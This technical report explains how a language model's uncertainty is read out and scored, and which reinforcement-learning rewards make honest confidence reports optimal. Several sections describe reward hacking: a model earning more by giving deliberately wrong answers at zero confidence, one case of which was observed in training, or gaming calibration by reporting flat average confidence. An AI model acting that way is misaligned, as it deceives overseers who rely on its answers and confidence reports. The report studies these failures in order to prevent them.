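# Reading a language model's uncertainty from its output tokens or from a separate readout

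## What an uncertainty readout is and how it is scored

An uncertainty readout is a procedure that turns a language model's output or internal state into a confidence score, or into a decision not to answer. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so anyone who relies on them needs another signal to decide whether to accept an answer or check it. In this report, "overseer" means the person, program or second model that makes this decision. Some readouts appear in the text, as when the model writes "I am 90% sure" or produces a special symbol that means "I don't know". Others do not appear in the text, and an engineer computes them from the model's probabilities or from the numbers inside the network.

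A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can produce. As the model processes a text, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers for every token position, and these lists are the model's hidden states. From the last hidden state the model computes one score per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

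$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software draws a token from this distribution or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that receive a high reward. The reward can come from a second model that predicts human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) or from an automatic check of the answer (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, RLVR). Each stage changes the model's weights, and therefore its hidden states and probabilities, so it can shift any readout even if nobody intended it to.

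### Five readouts on one question

In this invented example, a model is asked, "In which year did the lighthouse at Port Ellory first light its lamp?" It answers "1874", but the true year is 1871. The town and the readings below are also invented.

The simplest readout is stated confidence, often called verbalized confidence in the literature. The user asks the model to state how sure it is, and the model writes, for example, "1874, 90% confident". The "90" is ordinary text, sampled token by token like the year.

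Developers can instead reserve a vocabulary entry for uncertainty and train the model to use it. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added an abstention token, [IDK], and continued training so that some probability moves to [IDK] wherever the model's top prediction is wrong. A model trained this way might return [IDK] instead of a year. With a confidence token, the model still gives an answer, such as "1874", and a program then reads the probability of a reserved "confident" token, say 0.70.

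A token-probability score needs no new vocabulary and no extra training, because the model already assigns a probability to every token it writes. If "1874" consists of the tokens "18" and "74", with probabilities 0.90 and 0.40, the whole answer has probability 0.36.

The remaining two readouts use the model's hidden states. An auxiliary head is a small extra module trained on answers labeled right or wrong, and it might return 0.58 here. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained such a head to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, before the model had proposed any answer. A linear probe is simpler. It is a logistic regression (a weighted sum squashed into the range from 0 to 1) fitted to the hidden states of a model whose own weights stay frozen, and it might return 0.45.

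A readout has to be judged on many answers. Here the answer is wrong and the token-probability score gave the lowest number, but this one case doesn't show that it is the best readout. Even when 90% confidence is justified, the answer is wrong one time in ten.

### Scores from token probabilities

For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, the model's probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities. Products shrink as answers get longer, so many researchers take the mean token log-probability instead, and often exponentiate it to get back to a number between 0 and 1:

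$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

For the lighthouse this gives $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.60$. Averaging is a convention and does not always help. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested several such scores on eight models writing calls to software functions. The plain sum of log-probabilities usually separated correct calls from incorrect ones a little better than the average did.

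There is a deeper problem with open-ended answers. The probability of "Washington" is the probability of that wording, and the same model also spreads probability over "George Washington" and other ways of naming the same man. Multiple-choice questions avoid this. If the prompt lists the options and the model replies with a letter, the natural score is the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total for all the letters:

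$$c(a_k) = \frac{p(a_k)}{\sum_j p(a_j)}$$

Suppose the lighthouse question offers four years as lettered options, and the model gives the letters probabilities of 0.24, 0.44, 0.08 and 0.04. These sum to 0.80, so the normalized probability of the most likely option is 0.44/0.80 = 0.55. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated in this format, where the model sees the options labelled by letters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

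P(True), from the same work, carries the trick over to open questions. The model first proposes an answer. A new prompt then shows the question with the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false, and the score is the share of probability on "true":

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True}) + p(\text{False})}$$

With 0.54 on "true" and 0.18 on "false", the lighthouse answer gets 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.18) = 0.75. A program computes this score directly from the two probabilities, without sampling a verdict. Kadavath and colleagues reported that P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 0.5 when the prompt had no worked examples. Adding examples mainly improved calibration. Showing the model several of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, chiefly on short-answer tasks. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller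 models, plausibly because a model's own samples lie close to the limit of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

One can also measure uncertainty by asking the model the same question many times. Agreement is the share of samples that match the answer being scored. Entropy, $H = -\sum_a f_a \log f_a$ with $f_a$ the share of answer $a$, is zero when all samples agree and grows as the answers become more varied. If ten samples give 1874 five times, 1871 three times and 1847 twice, agreement for 1874 is 0.5 and the entropy is about 1.03. Semantic entropy is a variant that groups answers with the same meaning before counting. Agreement needs no access to the model's probabilities, which is an advantage with a commercial model, but the samples cost money. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, put the extra cost of some uncertainty methods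 at 2 to 20 times that of ordinary use, or more.

### Inside or outside the vocabulary

A developer chooses whether to sample the uncertainty report as text or compute it from the model's numbers, and separately chooses whether to train the model to produce it. Sorting readouts by whether they lie inside or outside the model's vocabulary mixes these two choices.

| | Model not trained for it | Model trained for it |
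|---|---|---|
| Sampled as text | Confidence stated on request | Stated confidence after SFT or reinforcement learning; an [IDK] that the model emits |
| Computed | Probability of the answer; P(True); linear probe | Probability of [IDK] or of a confidence token; auxiliary head trained together with the model |

In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) trained models to express confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. Sampling the digit would have given a stated confidence, but they instead took the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose a model puts 0.5 on "9", 0.3 on "6" and 0.2 on "2". Sampling returns one of the three digits, and returns 9 half the time, while the weighted average is always 6.7. The distinction matters because the two readouts differ even though the vocabulary and training are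 the same. An abstention token can also be read both ways. It is a refusal when sampled, but a program can track its probability even when another token is sampled.

A separate readout can be trained with or without changing the model. Training a probe changes only the probe, which reads the model's hidden states. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned their entire model along with the head, so the hidden states could also change to suit the readout.

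### Calibration and discrimination

The usual metrics need a confidence $c_i$ and a label $y_i$ for each answer, where $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Labels are easy to get for exam questions but hard for essays. Yang and colleagues point out that this is why so many results rest on trivia with a single right answer.

A readout has good calibration if its numbers match frequencies. Of 100 answers at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute by sorting $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averaging the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

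$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

ECE depends somewhat on where the bin edges fall. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. Lower is better for both scores.

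Discrimination is a different property: how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. With $C$ the set of correct answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones,

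$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|C||W|}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in W}\left(\mathbf{1}\{c_i > c_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}\{c_i = c_j\}\right)$$

A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

In practice, a ranking is used for selective prediction. The overseer sets a threshold, accepts answers that score above it, and abstains on the rest or passes them on. The outcome is measured by coverage, which is the share of questions that still get an answer, and by accuracy on those questions. The same threshold usually has to work for every kind of question, but a score that ranks answers well within each task can rank them less well across tasks. In the function-calling tests by Ye and colleagues, the average log-probability had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.76 on each of four tasks but 0.71 on the four pooled.

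A readout can score well on calibration and poorly on discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose a model gives ten answers, six of them correct. One readout, the flat score, returns 0.6 for every answer. Another, the split score, returns 0.99 for each correct answer and 0.90 for each wrong one.

| | Flat score | Split score |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.366 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.324 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

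The flat score puts all ten answers in one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is $(6 \times 0.4^2 + 4 \times 0.6^2)/10 = 0.24$, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every correct answer ties with every wrong one. With ten equal-width bins that include their upper edges, the split score's two values, 0.90 and 0.99, fall in separate bins. The correct answers contribute $0.6 \times 0.01$ to the ECE and the wrong ones $0.4 \times 0.90$, for a total of 0.366. The four wrong answers at 0.90 account for almost all of the Brier score of 0.324.

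The flat score does better on ECE and Brier, but an overseer should prefer the split score. A threshold of 0.95 on the split score accepts the six correct answers and rejects the four wrong ones. The flat score is the same for every answer, so any threshold accepts all ten or none.

The split score's poor calibration is also easy to fix. Mapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.90 to 0 brings both its ECE and its Brier score to 0. No mapping improves the flat score, because it can only replace 0.6 with another constant, and 0.6 is already the best one. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) writes the Brier score as the sum of a calibration term, which remapping can remove, and a refinement term, which depends on how mixed the correct and wrong answers are at each confidence level. The calibration and refinement terms are 0 and 0.24 for the flat score, and 0.324 and 0 for the split score.

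In practice, the map is fitted to a sample of labelled answers without changing the model. Temperature scaling divides the logits by one fitted number. Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. A strictly increasing map leaves AUROC unchanged, but a step function can change it slightly by creating ties.

Real readouts show the same split between calibration and ranking, though less neatly than the example. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, collected 23,391 candidate answers to olympiad mathematics problems from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The model's stated confidence averaged 0.79, but only 52% of the answers were correct. The raw confidences had an ECE of 0.278 and a Brier score of 0.302. Isotonic regression, fitted on some of the problems and tested on the rest,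 reduced these to 0.008 and 0.208, while AUROC stayed at 0.72. For another model, gemma-4-31B-it, the raw AUROC was 0.537 on one benchmark and 0.440 on the other. Its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones on the first benchmark, and on the second, wrong answers tended to get higher confidence.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared readouts of small Qwen2.5 models on 842 shared questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 after calibration, against 0.070 for agreement among ten samples. But the stated numbers were nearly flat, clustering near the overall accuracy, and they separated right answers from wrong ones about half as well as agreement did. Agreement therefore had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171, while a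 constant 0.28 would have scored about 0.20. A low ECE after recalibration is weak evidence that a readout is useful, because recalibration can give almost any score a low ECE.

Raw scores can be poorly calibrated and also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 short factual questions. Stated confidence and P(True) were close to certainty for almost every answer, and their AUROCs were 0.559 and 0.596. Agreement across 16 samples had an AUROC of 0.825.

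Not everyone ranks the two properties this way. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) call AUROC less interpretable and less useful for deployment, because a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. The objection is reasonable for a person who reads a single answer marked "90%". That reader has no labelled sample to rescale the number with, so answers marked "90%" need to be right about 90% of the time. A program that handles thousands of similar questions can rescale the confidences with a map fitted once, and after that the ranking matters most.

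Even the program's map is only as good as its sample. A score's calibration depends on the set of questions, and a score that is well calibrated on the whole set may be poorly calibrated on a subset. Matta and colleagues show that the flat score is perfectly calibrated on the whole set but badly off on the hard questions within it. Differences in accuracy also make it harder to compare calibration between models. If a model always reports 0.95, raising its accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts its ECE from 0.35 to 0.15 even though its confidence hasn't changed. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 between calibration error and accuracy across mainstream models and benchmarks.

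### Three questions about any readout

The first question about a readout is whether it stays calibrated after fine-tuning. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice tests, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it. Fitting a new map from scores to probabilities can correct an error of scale like this one, but it can't restore a ranking that fine-tuning has scrambled.

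A model can learn to game the readout without anything like deceit. If training rewards only low ECE, the model can learn to report its average accuracy for every answer. Its ECE is then zero, but the overseer learns nothing about any particular answer. The risk depends on whether training can affect the readout, either directly, through a reward on the reported number, or indirectly, through changes to the hidden states that a probe reads.

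Uncertainty readouts also differ in who can use them. Anyone who can read the model's answer can use a percentage stated in it. Token probabilities are available only to programs whose provider exposes them, and a probe needs the hidden states, which in practice limits it to the developer or someone running an open-weight model. Users can't rely on published calibration scores either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

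## Theory: which rewards make a truthful report optimal

For any reward used in reinforcement learning, we can work out in advance, with a little algebra, which report gets the highest reward and whether that report is truthful. The same algebra applies to abstentions and stated percentages.

### When abstaining pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where the developer picks $t$ between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's answer is right. (Any single answer is simply right or wrong, so $p$ here means the share of right answers among cases that the model cannot tell apart.) Answering then earns on average

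$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with $p = 0.7$ would score $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$ on average by answering, so it should abstain. With $p = 0.8$ it would score $+0.2$ on average, so it should answer.

Right-or-wrong grading is the case $t = 0$. A wrong answer then scores the same as an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why models still state plausible falsehoods after fine-tuning. Developers tune and choose models by their benchmark scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper surveyed grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit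 for abstaining. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong on more than three quarters of them. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

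They propose stating the penalty in each question of the benchmarks developers already use, rather than building more hallucination tests. No single rate of abstention suits every grader if the penalty is hidden, but if it is stated, the best rule under all of them is to answer when $p$ exceeds the stated $t$. The *Nature* version tests this on SimpleQA with four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

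Right-or-wrong grading provably favors guessing over admitting uncertainty. The proof can't settle whether leaderboards are what keeps models guessing, because that depends on how companies build and select models. But it applies directly to RLVR, where the right-or-wrong check is itself the reward.

### A reward for a stated percentage

Now let the model always answer and also state a confidence $q$. Write $a = 1$ if the answer is right and $a = 0$ if it is wrong. Plain RLVR pays $a$, so every value of $q$ earns the same. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty:

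$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

A right answer now earns $1-(1-q)^2 = 2q - q^2$, and a wrong one loses $q^2$. On average the model gets

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,(2q - q^2) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ is the expected reward lost by misreporting, and it is zero only when $q = p$. An honest report therefore has an expected reward of $p^2$, which is higher for answers that are more likely to be correct.

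In the invented lighthouse question, suppose "1874" has a 0.6 chance of being right and "1871" a 0.3 chance. An honest report earns 0.36 on average for 1874 and 0.09 for 1871, so the model should write "1874, 60% confident", even though 1871 is the true year. If it claimed 90% confidence in 1874, it would earn $0.36 - 0.3^2 = 0.27$ on average.

The square matters because penalizing the plain gap $|q-a|$ would not make a truthful report optimal. A right answer would score $q$ and a wrong one $-q$, for an average of $(2p-1)q$. The best report would then be 100% whenever $p$ is above one half and 0% whenever $p$ is below it.

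Unlike a reward for low ECE, the Brier-based reward also favors accurate per-question probabilities over always reporting average accuracy. Suppose a model faces two questions, with $p = 0.9$ on one and $p = 0.3$ on the other. Reporting the average, 0.6, for both gives an expected reward of 0.36 per question. Reporting 0.9 and 0.3 gives $(0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45$. A model that can't tell the two questions apart can't do better than reporting 0.6 for both, but it can increase its reward by learning to distinguish them.

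### Rewards that pay for deliberate errors

This formula fails if a developer drops the correctness term and keeps only the penalty $-(q-a)^2$. The honest report is still the best one for any given answer, but it earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is below zero unless the model is certain. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns exactly zero. Even at $p = 0.9$, an honest attempt averages $-0.09$, which is worse than the deliberate error. Damani and colleagues saw a model collapse into this behavior when they trained it on the Brier term alone. A calibration score would not reveal the problem, because answers marked 0% that are never right are perfectly calibrated.

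Keeping the correctness term isn't always enough. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule too, and swapping it in for the Brier term looks harmless:

$$R = a + a\ln q + (1-a)\ln(1-q)$$

An honest report earns $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds about 0.648. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the same threshold. A deliberate error reported with confidence close to 0 earns almost 0. With $p = 0.6$, the honest "1874" earns about $-0.07$, so the model would earn more by writing a year that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence close to 0.

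Too large a penalty weight can also make deliberate errors optimal. If the developer doubles the Brier term, an honest report has an expected reward of $2p^2 - p$. This is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so the model does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence, which earns zero.

| Reward | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Honest average | Deliberate error at confidence 0 pays |
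|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | $p$ | never, but any $q$ earns the same |
| Correctness and Brier | $2q - q^2$ | $-q^2$ | $p^2$ | never |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | $1 - 2(1-q)^2$ | $-2q^2$ | $2p^2 - p$ | if $p < 0.5$ |
| Correctness and logarithm | $1 + \ln q$ | $\ln(1-q)$ | $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ | if $p < 0.648$ |
| Brier alone | $-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | $-p(1-p)$ | unless the model is certain |

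A quick test for such loopholes is whether a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every stated confidence. If the model reports honestly, a slight rise in $p$ shifts a little weight from the wrong-answer reward to the right-answer reward. The report also changes, but a small change near its best value has almost no effect on the expected reward. A higher $p$ therefore raises the expected reward as long as the right-answer reward is the larger of the two. In the Brier-based reward the difference is $2q$, which is never negative. The logarithmic reward fails the test, because at $q = 0.1$ a right answer earns $-1.30$ and a wrong one $-0.11$. Damani and colleagues proved the condition in general. No fixed bonus for correctness can make the logarithmic score pass, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0.

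Under the logarithmic reward, a model gains by abandoning a question only when $p$ is low. Tan and colleagues warn that a model may give up on these questions while its overall accuracy still rises during training, which can make the damage hard to spot. A developer who still wants the logarithmic score can reduce its weight and keep stated confidences away from 0 and 1. The developer can also apply the confidence reward only to the text after the answer, so that it doesn't directly influence which answer the model gives. Damani and colleagues tried this with the Brier term.

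### Abstention and stated confidence are one problem

The threshold reward and the Brier-based reward look unrelated, but one is a sum of the other. Multiply the threshold reward by $1-t$. This doesn't change which choice is best at a given $t$, and the payments become $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Now suppose the model states $q$ once, and a program applies every possible threshold to it. The program counts the answer wherever $t$ is below $q$ and treats it as an abstention wherever $t$ is above $q$. Adding up the payments over all thresholds gives

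$$\text{right: } \int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = q - \frac{q^2}{2}, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^q t\,dt = -\frac{q^2}{2}$$

These are half of $2q - q^2$ and $-q^2$, the two values of the Brier-based reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the reward this way, by averaging over thresholds they assumed were equally likely.

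The sum also shows why a false report lowers the expected reward. A model that states 90% has to answer at every threshold up to 0.9. If $p$ is really 0.6, the model breaks even at $t = 0.6$ and loses $t - 0.6$ on average at each threshold above that. Between 0.6 and 0.9 these losses add up to 0.045, half of the $0.3^2$ that the model loses under the Brier-based reward. A model whose report is too low loses reward because it abstains at thresholds where answering would have gained reward on average.

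Other weights on the thresholds give other rewards. Without the factor $1-t$, the reward is $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. A truthful report is still optimal, but overstating confidence now lowers the expected reward more than understating it by the same amount. At $p = 0.6$, overstating by 0.2 lowers it by 0.077 and understating by 0.2 lowers it by 0.038, while under the Brier-based reward either error lowers it by 0.04. The logarithmic score puts unlimited weight on thresholds near 0, so its sum for right answers diverges, and Wu and colleagues had to cut off both ends of the threshold range to use it.

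Tan and colleagues proved that a smooth reward must be a weighted sum of threshold rewards if it meets three conditions: the honest report is optimal, a better answer never lowers the reward, and higher confidence in a right answer never lowers it. The developer may also add one fixed amount for right answers and another for wrong ones, as long as the amount for right answers is at least as large.

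### What an overseer gets from each

The incentives are the same, but the reports carry different amounts of information. The overseer learns from a sampled [IDK] only that $p$ was below the threshold the developer fixed in training. If that threshold was 0.75, the overseer can't distinguish an answer with $p = 0.76$ from one with $p = 0.99$. An overseer who needs 95% reliability therefore can't identify the answers that meet that requirement, and one who would accept 50% never sees the answers the model withheld.

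If the model states a probability, the overseer can choose the threshold for accepting its answer afterwards, and can use the same probability in applications with different thresholds. If a wrong answer does $L$ times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be $L/(1+L)$. For a program that suggests search terms, $L$ might be 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5. For a program that issues refunds, $L$ might be 19, which gives a threshold of 0.95.

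Developers can make abstention adjustable by stating $t$ in the prompt during training. An optimally trained model would then adjust its abstention to whatever $t$ an overseer chose, but when Wu and colleagues tried this, the model's refusals hardly changed with $t$. Damani and colleagues also note that a model rewarded for abstaining on hard questions may stop attempting them and so be unable to learn to solve them.

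It might seem that a program could recover the missing detail by reading the probability of [IDK] instead of sampling it. The threshold reward gives no reason to expect that. If the model abstains with probability $s$, it earns

$$(1-s)\,\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

on average. This is a straight line in $s$, so the best $s$ is 0 or 1 (unless $p$ equals $t$ exactly). An [IDK] probability that rises smoothly with uncertainty has to come from a different training objective, or from training that stopped short of the optimum.

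### What the proofs assume

All these results require correct labels. If the automatic check makes mistakes, the best report is the chance that the check passes the answer, which may differ from the chance that the answer is right. Suppose the check rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If the chance that the answer is right is $p = 0.6$, the check passes it with probability $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.56$, so the optimal report is 56%. The results also require each answer to be wholly right or wholly wrong.

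The proofs show which behaviour is best, but not that training reaches it. With stated thresholds, for example, the reward was sound, but the model still didn't learn to follow it. When training falls short, the weights on the thresholds matter because they determine whether overstating or understating confidence is penalized less.

The optimal report also depends on the training questions. If 60% of the answers a model gives in similar internal states are right in training, 60% is the best report for them. On a different mix of questions, only 30% of such answers might be right, and the proofs don't rule this out.

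### Readouts outside the reward

A proper scoring rule makes truthful reporting optimal only for the number it scores. RLVR doesn't score stated confidence, so it puts no direct pressure on that number. Its right-or-wrong reward does distort token probabilities, by pushing them towards certainty. Suppose three options have chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being right. A model that picks each option with that probability is perfectly calibrated, and it is right $0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 46\%$ of the time. A model that always picks the top option is right 60% of the time, so the reward favours giving that option a token probability of 1, even though it is wrong 40% of the time.

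*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) and *SanSi* (2026), both about models that choose among listed options, describe the same problem and a fix, in which the trainer subtracts the probability of the sampled option from that option's reward. The expected update then follows the gradient of half the Brier score, and the best probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pretraining does not need this fix because its loss is already a logarithmic score on the probability of the next token.

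A model trained with the Brier-based reward for a stated percentage still has an incentive to put nearly all its token probability on one answer. If it fully optimized that reward, it would write "1874" every time, with a token probability near 1, and then state 60%. Its stated confidence would be calibrated but its token-probability score would not, so evidence about one of these readouts can't be treated as evidence about the other.

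Auxiliary heads and linear probes usually have their own training loss, often the logarithmic score. The model can't exploit this loss through deliberate errors if engineers fit the head or probe to answers it has already given, because it can't change those answers. Wu and colleagues also read confidence from the critic, a network that some reinforcement learning algorithms train alongside the model to predict its reward. The critic minimizes a squared error, so its best prediction is again $p$, and it keeps learning while the model changes. A probe fitted only once doesn't keep learning, so if later training moves the hidden states, its readings can drift away from $p$, and no term in the reward corrects them.

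## Training experiments: tokens reserved for abstention or confidence

Engineers built classifiers that could decline to answer long before anyone trained a language model to do so. A program that sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes can have an eleventh output, "reject", for smudged digits that a person should read. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should reject. The abstention threshold $t$ from the previous section is Chow's rule, which *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies to language models. A language model has a vocabulary instead of a short list of classes, so its equivalent of the eleventh output is a new vocabulary entry.

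### An abstention token learned from ordinary text

The [IDK] token of Cohen and colleagues starts as a random embedding, with no meaning to the model. In ordinary training, the target at each position puts all the probability on the token that really comes next. IDK-tuning changes the target only where the model's top prediction is wrong, by moving a share $\lambda$ of it to [IDK]:

$$\lambda = \Pi\left(1 - \frac{p(\text{right token})}{\max_i p(i)}\right), \qquad \text{loss} = -(1-\lambda)\log p(\text{right token}) - \lambda \log p(\text{[IDK]})$$

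The constant $\Pi$ caps the share, and Cohen and colleagues set it to one half. In the lighthouse example, suppose that after "18" the model gives 0.40 to "74" and 0.10 to "71", the right token. Then $\lambda = 0.5 \times (1 - 0.25) = 0.375$, and the target becomes 0.625 on "71" and 0.375 on [IDK].

$\lambda$ measures how far the correct token's probability falls below that of the most likely token, although Cohen and colleagues call it an uncertainty factor. If a model splits its probability evenly over ten candidate years, including the correct one, $\lambda$ is zero. If it puts nearly all its probability on a wrong year, $\lambda$ is close to its maximum of one half.

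Because of the cap, the right token always gets at least as much of the target as [IDK]. [IDK] can still become the model's top prediction, because it gets part of the target in many contexts, while the right token differs between them. Suppose the model can't tell ten contexts apart, each has a different right token, and $\lambda$ is 0.4 in all of them. Averaged over the ten contexts, each right token gets a target of 0.06, while [IDK] gets 0.4.

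To keep the model from overusing the new [IDK] token, training adds a penalty wherever the model's top prediction is right. The penalty, $-\log(1 - p(\text{[IDK]}))$, pushes the token's probability down. Without the cap and this penalty, the model learned to put most of its probability on [IDK] everywhere.

Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B this way on a billion tokens of general text, with no labelled questions, and then tested it on short factual completions. Precision is the share of given answers that are right, and recall is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The two are equal for the original model because it always answers.

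| Benchmark | Original model | IDK-tuned: precision | IDK-tuned: recall | Semantic entropy: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 72.5 | 52.0 | 68.5 / 52.5 |
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 | 71.1 | 40.6 | 70.1 / 38.9 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 78.1 | 20.5 | 68.7 / 20.4 |

On TriviaQA, precision rose without lowering recall. On PopQA, recall fell by 15 points, which is more than two fifths of the questions the model used to get right, so "only a small decrease" understates the loss. Semantic entropy came close on two of the three benchmarks without any training, but it needs several samples per question, so much of the token's advantage is speed. The extra text itself didn't help, since training on it with the ordinary loss left Mistral's scores almost unchanged.

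The method also failed on the smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. Their initial probability of [IDK] was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss explode. BERT and the larger Pythia models didn't have this problem.

Cohen and colleagues also read 200 of the tuned Mistral's remaining errors. In 68.5%, the model gave the same wrong answer as before. In another 16%, it abstained in words, with an answer like "unknown", which a program that checks only for [IDK] would miss. For summaries, they set the software to ignore [IDK] because the token is likely to appear somewhere in a long text. The results therefore hold for short completions, and it isn't obvious what an overseer should do with an [IDK] in the middle of a paragraph.

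### A confidence token after the answer

*Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to follow its answer with one of two new tokens, "confident" or "unconfident", rather than replace the answer with [IDK]. The method, Self-REF, runs the original model on the training questions, appends "confident" to each right answer and "unconfident" to each wrong one, and fine-tunes the model on the result. Training on wrong answers would normally make the model more likely to repeat them, so Self-REF masks the gradient from those answers. The model still learns to write "unconfident" after them.

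A program then divides the probability of "confident" by the total probability of both tokens. Chuang and colleagues used this score for routing. A small model answers the questions on which its score is high and passes the rest to a larger, more expensive model. With Llama3-8B as the small model, they measured how many questions it had to pass on for the pair to match Llama3-70B alone.

| Score | MMLU (general knowledge) | OpenbookQA (science) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MedQA (medicine) |
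|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence token | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |
| Answer probability after fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Stated confidence, on request | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |

These rates depend on both the small model's accuracy and its confidence score. Fine-tuning helped it answer some questions that the 70B model, which was not fine-tuned, got wrong. The fair comparison is therefore with the second row, where the small model was also fine-tuned. The token performs clearly better on three benchmarks and only slightly better on GSM8K.

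Their calibration results are harder to use. On GSM8K they report an ECE of 0.019 and a Brier score of 0.400. Always giving 50% confidence would produce a Brier score of 0.25, and under the usual definitions a score of 0.400 implies a large calibration error. The paper may define one of the two metrics differently. The routing results don't depend on either metric.

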